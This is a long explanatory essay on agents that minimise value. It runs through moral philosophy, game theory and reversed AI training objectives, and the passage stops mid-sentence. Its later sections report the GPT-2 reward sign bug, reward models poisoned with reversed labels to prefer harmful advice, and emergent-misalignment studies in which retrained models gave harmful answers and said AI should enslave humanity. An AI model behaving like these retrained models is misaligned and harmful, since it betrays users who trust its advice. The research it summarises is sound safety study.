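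The philosopher Michael Stocker attacked the thesis in *Desiring the Bad* (1979), objecting that philosophers wrote as if only the good could attract. One of his counterexamples is acedia, a state in which someone sees all the good to be won but lacks the will or strength to pursue it. This is evidence that judging something good doesn't always move people to act. But it isn't evidence of minimising, because a minimiser's value judgements must reliably move it towards what it judges worst.

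Perverse acts are closer to a minimiser's choices, since the agent does them because they are bad. St Augustine worried that he had done one as a boy, when he and his friends stole pears and fed them to pigs. In the passage quoted in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustines Pear*, he can find no motive for the theft and says he had "no temptation to ill, but the ill itself".

The best-known example is Milton's Satan, who says in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thought that even he was pursuing something he saw as good. He might despise goodness as slavish and inglorious, and value "my intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". David Velleman rejected this reading in *The Guise of the Good* (1992). According to Fremstedal's *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?* (2019), Velleman objects that if Satan came to think that what he desires is really good, he would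 be "just another well-intended fool". In Velleman's view, Satan is satanic because he desires things he correctly judges to be unworthy of approval.

Velleman also gives a more human example, a man so bitter after a great disappointment that any attempt to improve things strikes him as absurd. He resolves never to do a good or desirable thing again. Fremstedal replies that nobody could be so disappointed without having lost something they valued. He argues that Kierkegaard describes almost the same despair, with all its rage and defiance, in someone who still acts under the guise of the good. Velleman's man is also not quite a minimiser, because his resolution rules out every good option but doesn't require him to pick the worst of the rest.

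Tenenbaum suggests that if badness as such attracted Satan, he should feel some attraction to disgusting food, badly played music and boring activities, since all of these are bad. He seems to have no interest in them. A minimiser of overall value might also never eat disgusting food, if it could always do something worse instead, such as start a war. But if Satan has to choose between a good dinner and a foul one, and nothing else depends on the choice, he will eat the foul one if he minimises overall value. If he picks the good dinner, he is at most minimising moral value, and may think highly of something else, such as his own freedom or pleasure.

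Philosophers disagree about whether people can do something because they judge it bad. *Can Evil Attract?* argues that it is hard to see how a negative judgement of an action could be an intelligible reason for doing it. Holmen argues that nothing in human agency rules out intentional evil, and that action theorists think otherwise because they have built the pursuit of the good into their idea of agency. In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz separates two claims. The first is that people can do something for the reason that it is bad. The second is that the features that make an action bad can motivate people who have no false beliefs about it. A bully who enjoys his victim's pain fits the second claim but not necessarily the first, because the pain may attract him without his caring whether it is bad. An agent that always picks the option it judges worst has to fit the first.

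*Is Satan a lover of the good?* (2000) argues that we have inherited two accounts of intentional action, one in which agents pursue goals and another in which they pursue value, and that we shouldn't merge them. On this view, Satan and people who hate themselves love success in what they do rather than the good. A minimiser fits this view, since it can pursue a goal with great skill without thinking the goal is worth anything.

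Anscombe argues persuasively that we don't understand people until we know what they saw in what they did. But an agent could be unintelligible to us and still exist, so her argument is less persuasive about which agents are possible. There is little evidence, though, that any person is like this. Fremstedal finds hardly any clear real cases and notes that Velleman seems to be making a claim about what agency allows rather than about human psychology.

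### Whose scale the agent minimises

Three dispatchers could all count as minimisers, each on a different scale.

The first makes herself ill by walking through a storm to deliver a customer's medicine. Like the soldier who died to save her comrades, she minimises her own welfare but does what she thinks best. The same would be true of someone who hated herself and thought she deserved to suffer, though we might dispute her opinion of herself.

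The second agent writes the wrong address on a parcel because the customer insulted her friend. If U is the customer's valuation, she minimises it, and most people would call this bad. She thinks the customer deserved it. Sen could criticise her if her desire for revenge would not survive reasoned scrutiny, but she has chosen a good way to get revenge.

The third likes her customer and thinks it would be best if his parcel arrived. She sees nothing good in losing it, not even amusement or a feeling of freedom. She writes the wrong address because she judges it the worst option, and she makes every other choice the same way.

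A maximiser of −U would behave like each of them on the relevant scale. Reversing the sign doesn't explain what the first two themselves valued, and once we know what that was, we can see that they were pursuing it. For the third, U is her own judgement of value. A maximiser of −U would write the same address, but it would think that losing the parcel was good, and she doesn't. So she is the only one of the three who minimises what she herself values. She is the person Sen described, and if she is possible, she is irrational, because everything she does conflicts with what she thinks she should do. Defenders of the guise of the good would say that we have misdescribed her. Under Lewis's principles of interpretation, we would look for another account of her beliefs and desires.

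It is much easier to build a program with this structure than to find a person who has it. WorstFish uses its scores only to choose moves, so it is doubtful that they amount to its own opinion of what is good. If they don't, WorstFish isn't an example of this structure. It has a strange goal but no internal conflict, and we have no more reason to call it irrational than Stockfish.

The third dispatcher would have trouble changing how she chooses. Suppose someone offers her a pill that would make her follow her own judgement from then on. She concludes that taking it would be better than refusing it, so she refuses.

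## How do minimisers behave when other agents are choosing too?

The dispatcher who refuses the pill can work out her worst option because nobody else's choice affects the result. When other agents also choose, her worst option depends on what they do, and they may act differently because she is a minimiser. In the examples below, each player's utility is a payoff fixed by the rules of the game, such as a sum of money.

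As with a single agent, a game among minimisers is the same as a game among maximisers with every payoff negated. But we can't work out how the negated game ends just from knowing how the original ends.

### Reversing every player's payoffs

A best response is an action that gives a player the result it likes most, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so nobody gains by changing alone. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) considers changes that replace each payoff with some function of itself. The only such changes that preserve the equilibria of every game are positive affine transformations, which multiply payoffs by a positive number and add a constant, although the constant may depend on what the other players do. For example, the equilibria stay the same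 if a player's winnings are multiplied by 5, or if she gets an extra $10 whenever her opponent makes a particular move. Multiplying by −1 is not a positive affine transformation, so it must alter the equilibria of some games.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of them. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
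| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the dominant choice for a maximiser, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. A maximiser gets 5 by defecting instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two maximisers therefore get 1 each, though both would prefer 3 each. A minimiser wants the lower number in each case, so its dominant choice is to cooperate. Two minimisers therefore get 3 each, though both would prefer the 1 each they would get if both defected. They are also in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

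Only the order of the four payoffs matters in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, which calls them temptation (here 5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0). Minimising reverses that order, so the sucker's payoff becomes the temptation and the punishment becomes the reward.

The spacing between the payoffs does matter if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose each player helps the other until the other fails to help, and then never helps again. Maximisers help by cooperating and minimisers help by defecting. A maximiser who breaks the arrangement gains 2 at once, by getting 5 instead of 3, and loses 2 at every later step, by getting 1 instead of 3. A minimiser who breaks it gains only 1 at once, by getting 0 instead of 1, and loses 2 at every later step, by getting 3 instead of 1. The arrangement holds for maximisers if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2,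 and for minimisers if it is at least 1/3.

If one player maximises and the other minimises, the maximiser defects and gets 5, while the minimiser cooperates and gets 0. Each gets the outcome it ranks highest, so there is no dilemma.

When each player has only two actions, you can find the new equilibria by drawing arrows between the cells of the payoff table. An arrow runs from each cell to any cell that a player would prefer and could reach by changing only its own action. *Ising model versus normal form game* (2009) identifies the equilibria in which no player randomises as the "wells", the cells that no arrow leaves. Reversing every payoff reverses every arrow, so the new equilibria are the cells that no arrow entered before.

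When a game has a third action, knowing a maximiser's best response to each of the other player's actions isn't enough to predict what a minimiser will do. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also defect and burn £10 of its own money, which lowers its payoff by 10 and doesn't affect the other player. No maximiser would do this, so two maximisers still defect and get 1 each. Two minimisers both burn the money and get −9 each. That is the lowest payoff in the game, so both get the result they most want and no longer face a dilemma.

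### The stag hunt

In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) traces another well-known game to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while a passing hare tempts each of them away. Rousseau gave no values for the animals, so suppose there are two hunters, and each gets 3 if both hunt the stag, 0 if he hunts it alone and 2 if he hunts hares.

| | Stag | Hare |
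|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Maximisers do best by hunting whatever their partner hunts, whether that is the stag or hares, while minimisers do best by choosing differently. A minimiser whose partner hunts the stag goes after hares, to get 2 instead of 3, and one whose partner hunts hares goes after the stag and gets nothing. This turns a coordination game into an anti-coordination game. If neither player randomises, there are two equilibria, each with one hunter going after the stag and the other after hares. Both minimisers would rather be the one hunting the stag, because that hunter gets nothing.

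If two hare hunters also get in each other's way, and so get 1.5 each, the minimisers are playing Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Hunting the stag corresponds to driving straight on. A minimiser who does it gets his best result if the other hunts hare and his worst if the other hunts the stag too.

With the original payoffs, one equilibrium is the same for minimisers as for maximisers. If each hunter goes after the stag with probability 2/3, the other can expect 2/3 × 3 = 2 from hunting the stag, the same as from hunting hares. Both hunters are indifferent between the two, and negating the payoffs doesn't change that. In any game, an equilibrium in which every player uses all of its actions with some probability is also an equilibrium for minimisers. But maximisers and minimisers react differently to a small departure from it. If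 one hunter goes after the stag slightly more than 2/3 of the time, a maximising partner always hunts the stag, which encourages the first hunter to do so even more. A minimising partner switches to hares, which leads the first hunter to hunt the stag less.

A maximiser and a minimiser have no equilibrium here without randomising, because one wants to match and the other wants to differ. Their only equilibrium is the same 2/3 mixture.

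### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player receives R and the other −R, as *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) sets it out. Minimising one's own payoff is therefore the same as maximising the opponent's. Suppose the row player receives these amounts from the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom | 3 | 4 |

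Each combination of aims leads to a different cell:

| Row player | Column player | Result | Row player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises | Maximises | Bottom, left | 3 |
| Minimises | Maximises | Top, left | 1 |
| Maximises | Minimises | Bottom, right | 4 |
| Minimises | Minimises | Top, right | 2 |

If only one player minimises, both players have the same preferences. A row player who minimises her own payoff wants R to be low, and so does a column player who maximises his. If both minimise, they are opponents again, but in a different game. The value of the game, which is what the row player receives when both play as well as they can, changes from 3 to 2. In terms of the negated payoffs, the value is −2, not the −3 we would get by negating the original value.

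The reason is that each player keeps the same actions. Without randomising, the two results are

max over rows of (min over columns of R) = 3,

min over rows of (max over columns of R) = 2.

This differs from a familiar fact about zero-sum games, though the two are easy to confuse. *Polynomial algorithms computing two lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (2021) states that a game has a saddle point, an equilibrium without randomising, if and only if its maxmin equals its minmax. The row player maximises in both of those, and only the order of the choices changes. In the formulas above, the row player maximises in the first and minimises in the second. The value would become exactly −3 if each player also took over the other's actions.

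The value can even rise when both players start to minimise. If the top row is (0, 8) and the bottom row is (1, 9), two maximisers choose bottom and left, for a value of 1. Two minimisers choose top and right, and the row player gets 8. This happens because her choice changes her payoff by only 1, while her opponent's choice changes it by 8, and the opponent is now trying to raise it.

An agent that minimises its own payoff also differs from an opponent who wants to minimise yours. A maximin player acts as if it faced such an opponent, even when the game isn't zero-sum. This assumption can be wrong without doing the player much harm. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) proves that two maximin players can each do better than in an equilibrium.

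Suppose that in a game of Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 4. A maximin driver swerves, because that guarantees him at least 1. Two maximin drivers therefore get 3 each, while in the equilibrium where each swerves half the time, they expect only 2 each.

### Games played to lose

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Bouton (1901) worked out the perfect strategy in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*. A position is safe to leave if, when each pile is written as a sum of different powers of 2, every power appears an even number of times across the piles. Piles of 9, 5 and 12 are safe, because they are 8 + 1, 4 + 1 and 8 + 4.

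Any move from a safe position makes it unsafe, since it changes only one pile. From an unsafe position, a player can always move to a safe one. She finds the largest power of two that appears an odd number of times, picks a pile that contains it, removes that power and adjusts the smaller powers in that pile so that each appears an even number of times overall. In Bouton's example, the opponent takes two counters from the pile of 9, leaving 7, 5 and 12. The right reply is to take ten from the pile of 12, leaving 7, 5 and 2. The empty table is also safe, so a player who always leaves safe positions eventually takes the last counter.

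If the player who takes the last counter loses instead, the game is ordinary Nim between two players who want to lose, and the strategy barely changes. A player makes the same moves as before until her move would leave only piles of one. Then she leaves an odd number of them instead of an even number. With piles of 1, 1 and 5, she would normally take all five, but under the reversed rule she takes four. Three single counters remain, and her opponent has to take the first and the last.

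The same player can therefore force a win under both rules, unless every pile starts with one counter. Of the 455 starting positions with three unequal piles of up to 15 counters, Bouton lists 35 as safe, so the second player can force a win in one out of 13 under either rule. Reversing both players' aims changes who wins by the ordinary rules, but almost every move leading to that result is the same.

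Chess changes much more in its losing version, where players try to get rid of all their pieces and must capture whenever they can. In *Losing Chess*, Watkins reports a computer proof that White can force a win by first moving the king's pawn one square (e3). Moving it two squares, one of the most popular openings in ordinary chess, loses. Several people who had studied the game, including chess grandmasters, told Watkins they had expected e3 only to draw.

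The proof contains about 863 million positions, and Watkins estimates that the search examined about 10¹⁶, roughly 100 times as many as the solution of checkers needed. Compulsory captures kept the proof manageable. Black has only one legal move in about 87% of the positions where it is Black's turn and the game isn't over. The project's website, *Losing Chess*, records that Anatoli Shmarlouski found an error in the endgame tables in 2019, after which Watkins issued a corrected proof. The later work *Antichess* describes a way for White to win in fewer than 80 moves, even if 50 moves without a capture or pawn move count as a draw. For the five hardest replies, it relies on a chess engine's evaluation that a win is forced instead of playing every line to the end.

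Losing chess differs from ordinary chess between two minimisers, because ordinary chess has no compulsory captures and ends in checkmate. Tom Murphy tested a closer match in *Elo World*, a paper in the Association for Computational Heresy's mostly humorous *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019*, by running a tournament between dozens of chess programs, many of them deliberately bad. One of these, worstfish, played the moves that Stockfish rated worst, as did the Lichess program of the same name that it later inspired.

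Worstfish came last with a rating of 189. A program that moved at random was rated 439, and the strongest version of Stockfish 2,644. A gap of 250 points on the Elo scale means worstfish should score about 19% against random play, counting a draw as half a win. A program called pacifist, which avoided checkmates, checks and captures where it could, was rated 287.

Playing to lose at chess is easy against someone who wants to win, because both players want the same result. It is much harder against another player who wants to lose, because each has to force the other to deliver checkmate. Murphy found that the weakest programs mostly drew with one another and almost never won. Worstfish won a few games by accident. In one, its opponent could have checkmated it at once but instead captured a piece with its queen. Worstfish's only legal move was to take the queen, which delivered checkmate.

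### Trading with a minimiser

Suppose the dispatcher minimises her own payoff and has a bicycle worth £10 to her and £8 to a neighbour, who is a maximiser. If both were maximisers, they would not trade, because she would want at least £10 and the neighbour would pay at most £8. As a minimiser, she will give the bicycle away and add cash, since every pound she hands over lowers her payoff further, and the neighbour will accept both. In general, a minimiser and a maximiser will agree on any gift from the minimiser to the maximiser.

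Once she has nothing left to give, she can still take on burdens. If storing the neighbour's rubbish is as bad for her as losing £6, she would prefer to do it for nothing but would put up with any payment below £6. Unlike an ordinary seller, she argues for a lower fee, and the neighbour is happy to agree.

She isn't being generous, though. If giving the bicycle away and destroying it would each cost her £10, she is indifferent between them. If she can accept only one of two offers, she takes the one that costs her more, even if the other would help her neighbour far more. People who trade with her do well only when the choice that harms her also happens to benefit them.

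Two minimisers can't give each other presents, because neither wants to receive one, but they can still trade. Suppose one has tea and the other coffee, and each values what it has at £5 and what the other has at £1. Two minimisers would swap, leaving each with something it values at £1, whereas two maximisers would keep what they have.

Rewards and penalties also have the opposite of their usual effect on a minimiser. An employer who fines the dispatcher for losing parcels gives her a reason to lose them. If he offers her a £20 bonus for every lost parcel and nothing for a delivered one, she delivers them all and he never pays. She would also welcome a threat to bring about the outcome with the lowest utility.

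### Reversing concern for others

So far, each minimiser has cared only about its own payoff. Many agents also care about other people's payoffs, and how a minimiser behaves depends on which of these concerns are reversed. Suppose an agent can divide money with a colleague in one of five ways, written with the agent's share first: (8, 3), (6, 6), (7, 0), (0, 7) or (1, 1).

| What the agent maximises | Choice |
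|---|---|
| Own share | (8, 3) |
| Own share + colleague's | (6, 6) |
| Own share − colleague's | (7, 0) |
| Colleague's share − own | (0, 7) |
| −(own share + colleague's) | (1, 1) |

The second agent cares equally about itself and its colleague. The third reverses the concern for the colleague, and gives up a pound it could have had with (8, 3) so that the colleague gets nothing. The fourth reverses only the concern for itself, and leaves the colleague better off than the second agent does. The last reverses both concerns, so it minimises the second agent's utility and leaves both people with almost nothing.

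An agent that minimises only its own share would also choose (0, 7), but only because its own share is £0. If (0, 0) were also available, it would be indifferent between (0, 0) and (0, 7), while an agent that maximises the colleague's share minus its own would still choose (0, 7).

When both players in a symmetric game care about their own payoff minus the other's, the game becomes zero-sum, as *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) explains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such players both defect, because defecting alone puts a player 5 ahead and cooperating alone puts it 5 behind. They get 1 each, like two ordinary maximisers, but neither would see getting 3 each as an improvement, because the difference between their payoffs would still be zero.

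## What happens when the sign of an AI system's objective is reversed?

A programmer can accidentally turn a maximiser into a minimiser by misplacing a minus sign. OpenAI's researchers made this kind of mistake in 2019 while training GPT-2, a program that continues a text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The program's output then depended on which parts of its objective had changed sign.

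### The GPT-2 incident

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted GPT-2 to continue book extracts in a "positive and happy" way. They asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations, and trained a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write text that the reward model scored highly. They told the labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it was cheerful.

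While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line, would have allowed a labeller to halt the training.

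OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result of the sign reversal "maximally bad output", but it was maximally bad only on the labellers' scale. The task was to write happy text, and the reversed model wrote explicit text rather than text about misery because the instructions ranked explicit text even lower. The labels were sound, and more accurate ones would only have helped the reversed model find what people disliked. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, by the pseudonymous Writer, describes a feedback loop in which the labellers kept marking the explicit text down, which taught the reward model more about what they hated, and the bug then led GPT-2 to produce more of it.

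### Reversing all or part of an objective

The objective had two parts. Write ρ for the original GPT-2, π for the version in training and r for the reward model's score. The researchers wanted to maximise

E[r] − β × KL(π, ρ).

The first term is the average score of the text that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the texts y that π writes. It is 0 if π writes exactly as GPT-2 did, and it grows as π favours texts that GPT-2 would rarely have produced. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in one experiment, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

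Either term can have either sign:

| Objective to maximise | What training favours |
|---|---|
| E[r] − β × KL | Fluent text that labellers like |
| −E[r] + β × KL | Nonsense |
| −E[r] − β × KL | Fluent text that labellers dislike most |
| E[r] + β × KL | Nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly |

Reversing the whole objective gives the second row, and the GPT-2 bug gave the third. This is puzzling at first, because Ziegler and colleagues report that the bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well as the reward. Writer notes that OpenAI never published the exact details and offers a plausible reconstruction, in which the error changed the sign of the penalty and then the sign of the total:

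−(E[r] + β × KL) = −E[r] − β × KL.

The penalty changed sign twice and so still worked, while the reward changed sign once.

We can also work out why the second row leads to nonsense. As a function of π's probabilities, the original objective is shaped like a dome, so its lowest point is at a corner, where the model writes a single text y with certainty. The divergence is then −log ρ(y), and the objective comes to

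r(y) + β log ρ(y).

A full minimiser looks for the text with the lowest value of this sum. Suppose a continuation has 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), as in the experiment, and each token's probability given what came before is 1/20 in ordinary text and 1/50,000 in nonsense. Then log ρ(y) is about −72 for the ordinary text and −260 for the nonsense. With β at 0.1, a value the researchers used for one of their summarising tasks, this difference makes the sum about 19 points lower for the nonsense. The researchers had scaled the reward model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 on GPT-2's own text, so the labellers' opinions would hardly affect which text the minimiser chose.

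If only the reward changes sign, the result is very different. Ziegler and colleagues give the best policy for the intended objective, which makes the probability of each text proportional to ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Reversing the reward changes this to

ρ(y) × exp(−r(y)/β).

This is the Boltzmann rule with the sign of the utilities reversed, except that each text starts with the weight GPT-2 gave it. Suppose GPT-2 writes three kinds of text, and β is 1:

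| Text | Score | GPT-2 | Intended training | Reward reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 2 | 30% | 76.3% | 1.8% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 23.7% | 31.2% |
| Explicit | −5 | 1% | 0.002% | 67.0% |

With β at 0.5, the reversed model would write explicit text 99.7% of the time. A nonsense string with a score of −5 would become more likely by the same factor as the explicit text, but it started out so improbable that nobody would ever see it.

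A reversed quantiliser also keeps its base distribution, which limits the harm it does. In this case, the base distribution makes the harm more effective because it keeps the output fluent. Reversing every part of a system tends to break it, but a system with only one part reversed can use all its other abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

Researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to seek low reward. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a companion model learns to find low-reward text so that the main model can learn to avoid it.

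### Experiments with reversed rewards

Some studies of training models on mathematics seemed to show that the sign of the reward hardly matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had already seen the test. They showed it the first 60% of each problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company, did so in 3.8%. On a test published later, both rates were 0%. If a model has memorised the answers, almost any training that gets it to state them in the right format can raise its score.

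Wu and colleagues therefore generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, using 700 of each kind for training and 300 for checking progress. The Qwen model improved steadily under correct rewards, but training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable gain. When they inverted the reward, making it 1 minus the correct one, performance collapsed quickly. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the earlier gains as unsettled, since other researchers attribute them to a bias in the training algorithm or to the strength of the model.

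The collapse is expected with a reversed reward, but it is weak evidence that the model was minimising skilfully, because almost any number is a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The model could get the inverted reward without doing any arithmetic.

Errors in labelling can also reverse some rewards and leave the rest alone. Suppose a right answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, but each label is reversed with probability γ. On average a right answer then earns 1 − γ and a wrong one γ, a difference of

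1 − 2γ.

With 30% of labels reversed, right answers still get a higher average reward than wrong ones (0.7 against 0.3), so a maximiser of expected reward behaves as if there were no errors. If more than 50% are reversed, it prefers wrong answers. Real training follows this pattern less neatly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most common mistake. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama's results got worse from 50%. During mathematics training, Llama learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones, so its reward rose almost identically whatever the share of errors, and the reward curve alone would not have revealed the problem.

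The sign can even be wrong for a single answer. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above a baseline and less likely if it scores below, so a small error in the reward model can make training discourage an answer it should encourage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures the smallest change to the reward model that would reverse the sign for each answer, and weights the answers in training accordingly. This weighting improved the true quality of the results.

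### Reversed preference labels

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, reversed the labels that reward models learn from. They wrote, with the help of an AI model, 1,000 questions asking for advice, each with one sound answer and one harmful answer, and labelled the harmful one as better. All the questions in a training set were medical or all were financial. As a control, they trained another copy on pairs of sound medical answers, labelling the politer one as better. They then tested each version on 799 new pairs from eight areas of life, including law, sport and relationships. For the reward model built on Llama, the results were:

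| Measure | Original | Medical labels reversed | Financial labels reversed | Politeness control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the harmful advice | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| Harmful score minus sound score | −37.1 | +2.6 | +3.6 | −3.0 |
| Prefers the harmful answer to open-ended questions | 0.5% | 16.9% | 36.9% | 0.1% |

The 1,000 reversed preference pairs had a remarkably large effect, given that the original model had learned from 26 million pairs. But the new model was far from the negative of the old one. Negation would have changed the gap from −37.1 to +37.1, but the gap after training was less than a tenth of +37.1. The new model still mostly preferred the harmless answer on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Its overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 83.8 to about 79.

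The model's internal workings also show that no simple reversal took place. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the results to get a score. Changing the sign of every weight would reverse every preference, but training left the weights almost unchanged and instead altered how the model represented the answers. The representations of sound and harmful answers became much more alike, with the angle between them falling from 27.6° to 3.5°. This also happened in the politeness control, but only the training on harmful advice also shifted the representations of harmful answers towards a higher score.

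Language models trained on the same pairs changed less. Puri and Prakash measured how often each model gave the harmful answer a higher probability than the other answer, after adjusting for length. This rose from 24.8% to between 54% and 71% for Llama, and from 22.5% to between 30% and 47% for Qwen, depending on the training method and the subject.

### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of bad training can also change how a language model behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *人工知能*, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions,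 compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the retrained model sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity.

The flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. A referee notes in the journal's *Peer Review File* that it doesn't appear if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. The model seems to learn something from examples in which the assistant harms people who trusted it.

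Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini with a reversed reward, which a grader gave for inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, or for insecure code. The models became increasingly misaligned on other subjects, although the only feedback they received was a score. They also became less coherent during training, so the researchers examined versions from before incoherent answers reached 5%. Some of the models produced written reasoning that referred to the model as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

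Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associate with a toxic character. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

It therefore takes little training to move a model between good and bad behaviour. One reason may be that broad misbehaviour is easier to learn than a narrow exception. Puri and Prakash describe work by Soligo and colleagues in which a model could learn to give bad advice in only one area, but learning to misbehave everywhere fitted the training examples better for the same size of change to the model.

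None of this shows that training produced a utility minimiser. Most of GPT-4o's answers to the unrelated questions remained acceptable, whereas a minimiser would give an acceptable answer only if it had no worse option or if the answer led to something worse later. The bad answers also resemble those of a stock villain more than those of an agent minimising human welfare, which would harm users more by giving them plausible false advice than by announcing that AI should enslave them.

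Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give further evidence against a wholesale reversal. The less similar a test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representations, the less harmful the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting the training material in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the misalignment by about half.

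Li and colleagues found that models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice changed in similar ways, but a model trained on insecure code changed in an almost unrelated direction. This is evidence against the idea that each kind of bad training reverses one shared set of values, which should have changed all three models similarly. When they removed the "insecure code" direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, that model became more misaligned. They also doubt that bad training makes a model switch to an evil character, because a model instructed to play one is equally evil on every subject, unlike the retrained models.

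### How far apart U and −U are

A program that maximises U needs only one more instruction to maximise −U, and an error in a single bit can reverse the sign of a stored number. The two functions therefore have very similar descriptions, even though they rank outcomes in exactly opposite order.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, which compares two reward functions without training an agent on either. It first adjusts both functions to remove differences that can't affect the best policy, such as a bonus for entering a state that the agent pays back on leaving. It then calculates the correlation c between the adjusted rewards over a chosen range of situations, and converts it into a distance:

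D = √((1 − c)/2).

EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions as √((1 − c)/2), where c is the correlation between their adjusted versions. Multiplying a function by a positive number leaves c unchanged, so EPIC doesn't count that as a difference. The adjustment only adds and subtracts averages of the rewards, so negating a function also negates its adjusted version. The correlation between R and −R is therefore −1, and the distance is √(2/2) = 1, which Gleave and colleagues prove is the maximum. *STARC* (2023) describes the same formula geometrically. If we scale both adjusted functions to length 1, EPIC is half the distance between them, and R and −R lie at opposite ends of a diameter.

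Applied to the parcel's three outcomes, with equal weight on each, the formula gives:

| On time, late, lost | Correlation with U | Distance from U |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11, 5, 0 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0, 10, 5 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0, 5, 10 | −1 | 1 |

Typing 11 instead of 10 has a small effect, but reversing the sign, which is just as small a slip, has the largest effect possible. A function unrelated to U (c = 0) is at a distance of 0.71 from U, so a designer who picked rewards at random would usually end up closer to U than one who got everything right except the sign.

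Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent trained perfectly on the wrong reward function loses at most an amount proportional to the distance D. If D is small, so is the loss. If D is 1, the loss may be large, but it may also be zero, for example where the agent's actions don't affect what happens.

### Outcomes worse than death

For most objectives that people give to machines, even the worst outcome is tolerable. For the dispatcher, it is a lost parcel. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky worries about a future AI whose objective, V, contains everything people care about. The outcomes that V ranks lowest are ones that people would consider worse than death, and reversing V's sign would turn a system that maximises V into one that pursues those outcomes.

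He calls the danger of such an outcome a hyperexistential risk, meaning a risk of anything worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. He thinks an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to such an outcome. He doesn't ask for the same distance from extinction, because he thinks it is impossible. Any system powerful enough to save the world, he argues, could destroy it after some simple failure, and most simple goals would kill people as a side effect. Designers can only prevent the errors that would lead to extinction, just as the makers of a calculator make sure that 17 + 17 doesn't come out as −34. Far fewer outcomes are worse than death, and a system would have to single them out, so designers may be able to stay well away from them.

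An accurate V also tells an extorter what to threaten. Suppose a system values carrying on with its plans at 50 and giving in to a demand at 40, and the extorter threatens something it values at −1,000. If the extorter would carry out the threat with probability p, refusing is worth

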